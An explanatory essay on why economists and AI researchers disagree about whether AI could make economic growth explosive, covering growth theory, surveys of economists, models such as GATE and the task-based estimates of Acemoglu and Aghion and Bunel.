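# Economists, AI researchers and explosive growth: why they disagree and whose expertise should count

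## What explosive growth means and how far apart the forecasts are

Economists and AI researchers have published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, and the highest is about four hundred times the lowest. Most of the economists expect AI to add at most one percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. Some AI researchers and a few economists expect it to make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, which is known as explosive growth. Both sides use the same growth theory, and a handful of its terms come up in almost every argument.

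### Growth and explosive growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same total for the world. The growth rate is the yearly percentage change in either figure, adjusted for inflation. In rich countries, GDP growth has mostly stayed near 2 or 3 percent since the Second World War.

Because growth compounds, a higher annual rate greatly shortens the time output takes to double. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years and grows about sevenfold in a century. At 30 percent, it doubles in under three years and grows about sevenfold in seven and a half years.

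In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive in a year when real gross world product exceeds its highest previous level by 30 percent. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes recovery from a collapse. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate a version in which growth runs at ten times its usual rate for at least a decade. More loosely, the term means growth at around ten times today's rate in rich economies, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year.

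### The ideas behind the models

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. One of the simplest, which Erdil and Besiroglu use for part of their argument, is

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and α is a number between zero and one that they set at 0.7. With that value, 1 percent more labour yields about 0.7 percent more output, and 1 percent more capital about 0.3 percent.

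The last letter, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose labour grows by 1 percent in a year and capital by 3 percent. Together they account for 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 points of growth. If output grew by 2.5 percent, the remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth. Economists usually interpret TFP growth as better technology and organisation, but because it is a residual, it also includes measurement errors.

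Ideas differ from other inputs because everyone can use the same idea at once without wearing it out. Economists call such things non-rival. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives the examples of a drug design and a chip architecture. A second factory with the same workers and machines as the first doubles output without anyone having to invent the product again, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines and also improves its designs will more than double its output.

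The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, or one task, can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If an economy makes its output from two equally weighted tasks, and machines make one of them a hundred times more plentiful while the other stays the same, the effect on output depends heavily on this elasticity. Under the standard formula, output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is one half, output does not quite double, and making the automated task even more plentiful could never push it past double. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit total output however cheap the others become. Economists call these scarce tasks weak links, or bottlenecks.

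A conditional forecast is one made on the assumption that something else has happened. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report a median unconditional growth forecast of about 2.5 percent a year in every group they surveyed. The median was around 4 percent on the assumption that AI progress is rapid.

Mixing up the two kinds of forecast is misleading because people can reach the same overall probability for opposite reasons. Someone who doubts the economics might think it 90 percent likely that AI will learn to do nearly all work, but give explosive growth only a one-in-nine chance if that happens, which comes to 10 percent overall. Someone who doubts the technology could also reach 10 percent, by giving such AI a one-in-nine chance of arriving and being 90 percent sure that explosive growth would follow. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance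 of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, which covers both steps. By their account, Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report did much to start the current debate, gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance on the condition that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. If that is right, Davidson was a good deal more doubtful about the economic step than the raw figures suggest.

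### The published forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. The table gives his figures for five that show the range. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, based a low estimate on the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at the bank Goldman Sachs produced higher estimates. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which machines come to do every task. GATE, a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI, links investment in computing to automation and automation to growth. The last column is calculated from these figures and shows where output, starting from 100, would stand after ten years at the stated rate. For the first three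 rows, it adds the gain from AI to a baseline of 2 percent growth, which alone would bring output to 122.

| Forecast | What it measures | Figure | Setting | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | TFP | +0.07 points a year | US, next ten years | 123 |
| OECD (2024) | TFP | +0.25 to 0.6 points a year | US, next ten years | 125 to 129 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity | +1.5 points a year | US, ten years after widespread adoption | 141 |
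| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Output | 18 percent a year | Full automation within 20 years | about 520 |
| GATE (2025) | Gross world product | 30 percent a year | Default settings, rate reached by 2035 | about 1,380 |

The rows measure slightly different things. A gain in TFP usually brings extra investment, so output rises by somewhat more than TFP does; the OECD team's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP become 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. Cunningham's summary column lists 18 and 30 percent as additions to growth, but the extracts below it give them as total growth, so the true additions are two or three points smaller. AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts as 25-fold, but that comes from dividing Korinek's yearly rate by Acemoglu's total for a decade. The gap between their yearly rates is more than 200-fold.

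None of these corrections closes the gap between the forecasts. Twelve of the fourteen estimates add 2.8 points a year or less, and the other two are Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and GATE's 30 percent. If the forecasters were all answering the same question with different degrees of optimism, we would expect some estimates in between. The lack of any suggests that they were answering two different questions. The twelve lower estimates mostly concern what AI of roughly the present kind will do as firms adopt it. Korinek and Suh ask what happens if machines can do everything, and in GATE, computing power grows until machines can do nearly everything.

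Not all the researchers who produced the high figures treat them as predictions. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, saying that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years. Erdil thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive, and he allows that the model could be wrong.

### What economists say in surveys

In October 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, opened a talk at Stanford with a survey of leading growth economists. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he said they expected growth of about 2 percent a year over the coming century, and most gave a 90 percent range of 1 to 4 percent. The economists he named included Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon.

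This is probably the survey that Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, ran in 2019 and 2020. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten participants. Jones and Gordon are among them, along with Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson and Melissa Dell. Deaton is not, so the match is not certain. The institute wanted growth projections through 2300 to estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, a purpose unrelated to AI.

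The team interviewed each economist for about two hours. Participants first answered practice questions, then eleven questions with known answers that tested how well they judged their own uncertainty. They then gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Rennert and colleagues found that most of the median estimates implied slower growth than in the past hundred years. The panel regarded sustained growth above 4 percent as "highly unlikely but not impossible", and the 1st and 99th percentiles of the combined distribution for long-run growth were −0.6 and +4.4 percent a year. The economists most often named rapid technological advance as a possible cause of high growth.

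A panel of distinguished growth economists, asked for extreme outcomes as well as best guesses, gave almost no probability to anything like permanent explosive growth. They had good historical reason, because no country in the records the team used has kept income per person growing faster than 3 percent a year for a full century. The team also cut the most extreme paths from its statistical projections, pointing out that growth of 5 percent a year through 2300 would raise the average person's income above $10 billion.

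Yet the survey is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because an average over 280 years can hide a short burst of explosive growth. A decade of 30 percent growth followed by 2 percent from then on would average about 2.9 percent a year through 2300, well within the panel's range. The burst would be visible only in averages over shorter spans, such as 2020 to 2100, when the same decade would lift the average to about 5 percent. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, and nobody asked the panel to suppose that machines could do most human work.

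The Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, has run polls about AI among a wider group of prominent economists. In the earlier one, *AI and Productivity Growth*, from about 2023, it asked its US panel whether ten years of AI use would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over the following two decades. Of the 38 who answered, 18 agreed, 19 were uncertain and one, William Nordhaus of Yale, disagreed. Deaton agreed and Acemoglu was uncertain. The center also asked whether the effect would be substantially bigger than that of the internet, and 25 were uncertain, eight agreed and five disagreed.

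The centre asked again in late 2025, this time about growth over the next ten years. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, which weights answers by confidence, 46 percent of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European panel answered almost identically. These results don't suggest that economists dismiss AI, but neither poll defined "substantial". Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that productivity growth would rise by half a percentage point or more. An economist can therefore agree while expecting a rise of only half a point, which a forecaster of explosive growth would count as disagreement.

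### Who is in each camp

On the AI side, the best-known forecasts come from individuals speaking for themselves. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* gathers several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s; if it doubled every year, that would be 100 percent annual growth. Alma Mater reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a 40 percent chance of a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures much of its energy, by 2040. People who make striking predictions in public are not a fair sample of their field, and Karger and colleagues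 found a median of only 2.5 percent in every group.

Economists have also developed models of explosive growth themselves. In 2001, Robin Hanson published a model in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent once machines do most jobs. Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed in 2018 that automating research could, under certain conditions, make growth rates rise without limit. Aghion's 2024 forecast with Simon Bunel is for about one extra point of growth a year over the coming decade. Korinek also appears at both ends of Cunningham's list, at 18 percent with Suh and, a year earlier, at 2.8 points with Martin Baily and Brynjolfsson. Neither pair of results is necessarily contradictory, since the larger result depends on a degree of automation that the smaller one does not assume.

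Jones is harder still to place, because both sceptics and believers can cite his paper with Christopher Tonetti on weak links. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the paper has output only 4 percent higher by 2040, but also a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

Not all AI researchers expect explosive growth. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and formerly head of AI at Tesla, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected AI to blend into the existing trend of about 2 percent growth, much as computers and the internet had done.

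## The case that AI could make growth explosive

The case for explosive growth begins with the fact that an economy can invest part of its output in making more machines, but not in making more workers. People have children for their own reasons, and a child takes some twenty years to become a worker. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu adds that labour is by far the largest input, with wages taking 65 to 70 percent of world output. If AI could fully replace workers, the economy could buy more of its largest input whenever it had money to invest. AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than people for this to work, and Besiroglu remarks that a machine for duplicating humans would have the same effect.

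### When capital can replace labour

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the theory in a few lines. They write output as

Y = F(A × K, B × L)

where F is a production function, A measures how productive each unit of capital is, and B does the same for labour. (Here A belongs to capital alone, whereas TFP raises the productivity of every input.) Today the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than one, so extra machines are worth little without extra people to work with them. If labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 23 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out ones doubles. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going. What has kept it going is B, which has improved by about 2 percent a year in rich countries.

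Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, equally well. Output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × K + B × L

The number of people hardly changes while K keeps growing, so the second term soon makes up a tiny share of the total, and

Y ≈ A × K

In this formula, A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Since capital can now build more capital, Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, then

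yearly change in K = s × A × K − d × K

and dividing by K gives

growth rate of K = s × A − d

K no longer appears on the right-hand side, so growth does not slow as machines accumulate. The millionth machine adds as much output as the first. If A is constant, output grows at the steady rate s × A − d. If A improves at a rate g, output grows at roughly g + s × A − d, and this growth rate rises every year because A does.

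If an economy saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year, and has an A of 1, its output grows by 20 percent a year. An A of 1 means that a machine produces output worth its own cost in a year. If A starts at 1 and improves by 3 percent a year, growth starts at 23 percent and rises to 32 percent after ten years and 43 percent after twenty.

The starting value of A matters a great deal. In today's rich countries, each dollar of capital goes with very roughly 35 cents of output a year. If A started at 0.35 and the other numbers stayed the same, growth would begin at about 7 percent and take about thirty years to reach 20 percent. Full substitution leads to explosive growth quickly only if the machines that replace workers are cheap relative to what they produce.

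### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost from the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. In 2023 it cost about $30,000, and they allow another $10,000 a year for electricity. At a realistic rate of use, it performs about 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain is 10^15. So if AI software were as efficient as the brain, one chip could do at least one person's work. Suppose that work is worth $40,000 a year, far less than the average American worker produces. After electricity, that leaves $30,000, enough to repay the chip's price in a year.

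Even a payback this quick does not guarantee that the stock of chips will grow. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years, so about a third of the stock wears out annually. With A at 1 and a saving rate of 25 percent, s × A − d is 0.25 − 0.33, so the stock shrinks by about 8 percent a year. If the owners reinvested everything they earned, it would grow by about 67 percent a year.

In their full calculation, AI workers use ordinary capital as human workers do, and technology does not improve. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. They estimate that an AI worker costs $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. This is equivalent to an A of 1.5 and no wear. If about 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, they find that the economy must save 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have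 done.

The required saving rate is probably somewhat higher, because the formula treats the $15,000 as the price of buying an AI worker outright, when it is the cost of one for a year. On the same figures, buying one would cost nearer $19,000, and the required saving rate would be about 47 percent.

The estimate for the brain makes a larger difference. At Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save all of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices. But they expect prices to fall, because the cost of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, which makes it sixteen times cheaper after a decade. Their estimate leaves out robots and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. It also leaves out the cost of training the AI, on the grounds that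 developers can spread it over a vast number of copies.

Doubling a country's population may double its output without making anyone richer. AI workers are supposed to raise output per person, which may be harder without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, but they answer that bringing everyone up to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times over and require no new inventions.

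### Automating production without automating research

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. They consider several objections, including that people might save less as they grew richer. Under the usual assumptions about how willing people are to postpone spending, saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Income would also shift from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more.

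Another objection is that the economy depends on land and other natural resources, which no machine can produce. Trammell and Korinek calculate what happens if output is

Y = A × K^a × W^(1−a)

where W is a fixed amount of land, a is capital's share of income after automation, and A is now TFP. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so output growth equals g + a × (output growth), or g / (1 − a). If capital's share is 33 percent, as it is today, TFP growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of 1.5 percent. If automation raises capital's share to 95 percent and leaves 5 percent for land, the same TFP growth gives 20 percent. Growth no longer accelerates without limit, but it settles at more than ten times its old rate.

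The argument also doesn't depend on a sudden drop in the price of AI. If someone can build machines that do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them cheaper than workers. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it. They don't give a date or a probability.

### How ideas add to the feedback

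So far technology has either stood still or improved at a steady rate. In a semi-endogenous growth model, it improves because researchers find ideas, and the idea production function describes how quickly:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−φ) × R^λ

A is again TFP, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated the ratio λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy. At that ratio, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise TFP by about 25 percent, but no further. Steady progress therefore requires a research workforce that keeps growing.

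With human researchers, that workforce ultimately depends on population. With AI researchers, it can grow with the economy. Suppose that AI does all the work, that output is A × K^b, and that research effort rises in proportion to capital. The exponent b shows how output responds to more machines, AI workers included, when technology stays the same. Since capital grows in step with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−b)). Putting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of A proportional to

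A^(λ/(1−b) − φ)

If the exponent is positive, better technology makes technology improve faster, and growth accelerates. This happens when

λ/φ + b > 1

With Bloom's estimate of 0.32, b has to exceed 0.68. An economy that duplicated every factory, office and worker should roughly double its output, which puts b close to 1. The condition therefore holds by a wide margin, even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

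This kind of growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would take only fifty years. Economists call the end point a singularity. No real economy could reach it, and Besiroglu says that physical constraints would make the model fail at some point, but that the model does not show where.

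Explosive growth is much less certain if AI automates research but people still do the production. Trammell and Korinek show that growth accelerates in this case only if λ/φ is above one, and Bloom estimates it at about a third. There could still be a long burst of progress. If software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, as many as there are human researchers in the world, and this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The ratio is also much higher in some fields than in the economy as a whole, and Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software.

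### The argument from long history

The same feedback may have driven growth in the distant past. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which in turn produced more food. The economist Michael Kremer used this mechanism in 1993 to explain why population growth had sped up over millennia. David Roodman fitted a related model to long-run output in 2020. On this view, explosive growth would continue an old pattern, and the steady growth of the past century is the exception. Besiroglu finds this the most persuasive part of the case.

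*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the pattern with the dates when world population doubled. The last column gives the growth rates those dates imply.

| Period | World population | Years to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1100 | 200 to 400 million | 1,100 | 0.06% |
| 1100 to 1760 | 400 to 800 million | 660 | 0.11% |
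| 1760 to 1900 | 800 million to 1.6 billion | 140 | 0.5% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 to 3.2 billion | 60 | 1.2% |
| 1960 to 2000 | 3.2 to 6.4 billion | 40 | 1.7% |

The early rows are uncertain. If 126 million people were alive in year 0 instead of 200 million, growth was the same in the first two periods, and the acceleration before 1760 disappears. An error of that size is quite possible. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that much of the ancient data comes from an atlas McEvedy and Jones compiled in the 1970s, and that nobody has done much better since. The later acceleration is much more certain. Even if the figure for 1760 were 20 percent too low, population would have grown nearly three times as fast from 1760 to 1900 as from 1100 to 1760.

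The record thus strongly supports one great acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution, but only weakly supports a continuous one. That weakens the argument, because a single jump could have many causes, while a steady acceleration over thousands of years would point to a lasting feedback. Hanson, for example, has described economic history as a series of separate growth modes. Trammell and Korinek draw a more modest conclusion from the Industrial Revolution: "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again."

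In the semi-endogenous model, the acceleration stopped because people had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Davidson's 2021 report proposed that AI could restore the feedback, since ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Accounts differ on what his 30 percent probability refers to. Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as conditional on advanced AI. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he gave a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100. If the second account is right, his figure covers the arrival of the technology, and growth would still have to accelerate afterward.

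### Feedback that starts in AI research

Recent work has moved from the whole economy to the part that AI companies expect to automate first, their own research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one speeds up research in others. For instance, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. They prove that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

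In one simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Five percent is enough because the feedbacks from different sectors add up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a simpler description, in which each sector has a strength r, the number of times its output doubles when its cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if the strengths sum to more than one. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would fade by itself, but it would accelerate if chip design contributed another 0.3.

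Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite estimates for software on both sides of that line: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. The chess data are unusually good because volunteers who improve the open-source engine Stockfish must first test each change in games against the existing version. Besiroglu's team could compare the number of tests with the computing time that successful changes saved. Davidson and his coauthors give software alone about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration once AI does all the research. They raise that to about 90 percent if chip design is also automated and robots run the chip factories. Both figures leave out regulation and other human efforts to slow AI down.

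In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions an assumption behind all these estimates, that a big enough research team can make technology advance at any speed. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly researchers find better ways to divide up their work. If these improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the explosion goes ahead without delay. Slower improvement would delay it, and very slow improvement would leave growth higher but no longer accelerating. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, but notes that hardly anyone has studied the question.

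The six-year figure is best treated as showing that the feedback can be fast under plausible settings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with economic feedback included, among the remaining work.

### What GATE assumes and yields

The GATE model simulates the whole transition, including the years when AI can do only some tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that investment in the model pays for more chips, faster chips and better algorithms, which expand the AI workforce and raise the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks left to people limit total output.

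Potlogea and Ho expected explosive growth near full automation, but in their default simulation it came much earlier. Growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI could do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passed 30 percent when AI could do between 50 and 70 percent. They then added three kinds of friction: AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and workers could not move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

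Other results from the same model are hard to believe. The default run has growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output, because workers earn about $50 trillion a year and reaching full automation sooner would be worth an enormous sum. Adding the first two frictions lowers the investment only to about 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap between this figure and what companies spend, and they say investors may know something that the model leaves out. The gap is a serious weakness because the same investment produces the model's rapid growth.

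GATE also omits robotics and the time firms need to adopt new technology, and including either would slow the growth it predicts. But it leaves out TFP growth too, which would speed growth up. Potlogea and Ho themselves advise against near-certainty in either direction.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's objections and odds

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case on three drivers: the feedback from ideas, the rapid growth of an AI workforce, and a one-off surge in output that could be large enough to count as explosive growth. If AI made 90 percent of tasks almost free, people moved into the remaining 10 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one half, output would rise a hundredfold. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of 26 percent a year, but over 50 years it is less than 10 percent. They consider the surge their weakest argument, partly because it assumes unlimited AI labour.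 They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force.

They then consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow even if AI could do nearly all work.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rewards for using it are huge, and Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad | Unlikely |
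| Land, energy or capital runs short | Built-up land is only about 1.5 percent of habitable land | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks add the most output, so growth bunches near the end | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work without people | Large gains are possible even if people keep some tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | GDP revisions show no consistent bias in the past | Unlikely |
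| Ideas become too hard to find | A growing AI workforce could be enough without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | Output still rises eightfold if people keep a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is one third | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are far away | Very unlikely |

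Erdil and Besiroglu treat the objection about scarce inputs more cautiously than the table suggests. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the early farming era, and over that span one crucial input, labour, stopped keeping pace with output. A simple statistical rule gives about a 40 percent chance that another such bottleneck will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. They lower this figure because they cannot find a convincing candidate for the next bottleneck.

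If nine objections to explosive growth each had an 8 percent chance of being right and were independent, the chance that all nine were wrong would be only 47 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which makes it more likely that all nine are wrong. For example, a very capable AI would be good at getting around several bottlenecks at once.

Their roughly even odds are for such AI arriving and explosive growth following. Elsewhere, they give the same odds for explosive growth if such AI arrives, and they call any estimate below 20 percent for this unreasonably low. The two statements are consistent only if such AI is almost certain to arrive. In his interview, Besiroglu was more confident that explosive growth would follow from such AI, putting the chance at about three in four.

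### What the models take as given

Most of these models assume AI that can do nearly every task, including physical work. Besiroglu cites estimates that about 30 percent of work in the US economy could be done remotely, and he thinks that automating this share would not be enough for many of his arguments. Trammell and Korinek add that people keep inventing new kinds of work, so forecasts based on a list of today's tasks may underestimate how far away full automation is. But they argue that machines that matched every basic human ability could do the new tasks too.

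Most published forecasts of when automation will arrive concern AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for more than 99 percent automation of AI research and development. Lermen (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. If these forecasts are right, the software loop could start within a few years. Robots that can build chip factories, care for patients or repair roofs would take separate advances and would also have to be cheap. The industrial robots that Erdil and Besiroglu mention cost about $100,000 each, more than three times the price of the chip in their calculation.

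## The case that AI will add little to growth

The models of explosive growth assume machines that can do nearly everything. Economists who expect small effects start from the AI that firms can already buy, and estimate how much of the economy's work it affects and how much it saves on that work. The best-known estimate is from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which finds that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

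### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either people or machines do each one. To get from single tasks to the whole economy, he relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP = GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If a task accounts for 5 percent of GDP and a new tool makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5 percent. When the change is small, firms add almost nothing to that gain by reorganising around the cheaper task, because in a competitive economy they already use their workers and machines about as profitably as they can.

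The theorem can be badly wrong about large changes. If one of two equally weighted tasks became a hundred times more plentiful, a calculation that kept the original shares throughout would show output rising tenfold, whatever the elasticity of substitution. With the elasticity of about one half that Acemoglu uses, output would less than double, so in his model the theorem would overstate the gains from a large change.

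### Acemoglu's calculation

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% of GDP | Ratings of 19,265 work tasks by GPT-4, weighted by wages |
| Exposed tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A cost study of computer vision |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% of GDP | 20% × 23% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | Two experiments |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | US industry statistics |
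| Saving on all costs | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. The 27 percent is the average of two experimental results. Office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved requests 14 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a job 55.8 percent faster, because the job suited the tool unusually well. Including it would raise the total to 0.89 percent.

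The gain comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. Extra investment would bring the rise in GDP to around 1 percent over the decade, or about 1.5 percent at most. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes a total of 0.71 percent from an earlier draft, and that figure still circulates. The difference seems to come from the labour share, which the draft put at 57 percent.

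Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the experiments all involved tasks that AI can learn easily. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as in boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn because the answer depends on context and nobody has a large, reliable record of correct diagnoses. He assumes that 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only 7 percent of labour costs on the rest. These assumptions, which he calls speculative, reduce the average saving on labour to about 22 percent and the total to 0.53 percent.

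The number of tasks AI affects matters less to the dispute than how much it saves on each one. Even if AI helped with every task in the economy and always paid for itself, a 14.4 percent saving would add less than 1.5 points a year to growth. The saving is this small because it comes from experiments on workers who used AI as an assistant. A machine that did the whole job for a tenth of the wage would save 90 percent of the labour cost, but the experiments did not test that case.

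### Other values in the same formula

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own values into Acemoglu's formula and get a gain ten times as large as his. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares both sets of values with those from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes three possible paths to 2030. The table leaves out the middle one.

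| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of these in which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 13.4% in six years |

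Nearly half of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from exposure, and about a third comes from profitability. On profitability, Aghion and Bunel have the better argument. The 23 percent is the share of exposed tasks for which AI would be profitable at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. They cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which would make about half of the exposed tasks profitable within the decade. Acemoglu considers even a 10 percent annual fall "quite aggressive", since firms also have to pay for programming and data. He is right that those other costs matter, but they don't justify a baseline in which costs don't fall at all.

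Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent figure for exposure is less secure, because it comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks themselves. They also have to assume that exposed work makes up the same share of GDP as it does of tasks. Raising only Acemoglu's profitability figure to 50 percent would give a gain of 1.4 percent over ten years, still just 0.14 points a year. The formula's result depends heavily on inputs that are still disputed, and Aghion and Bunel's own estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

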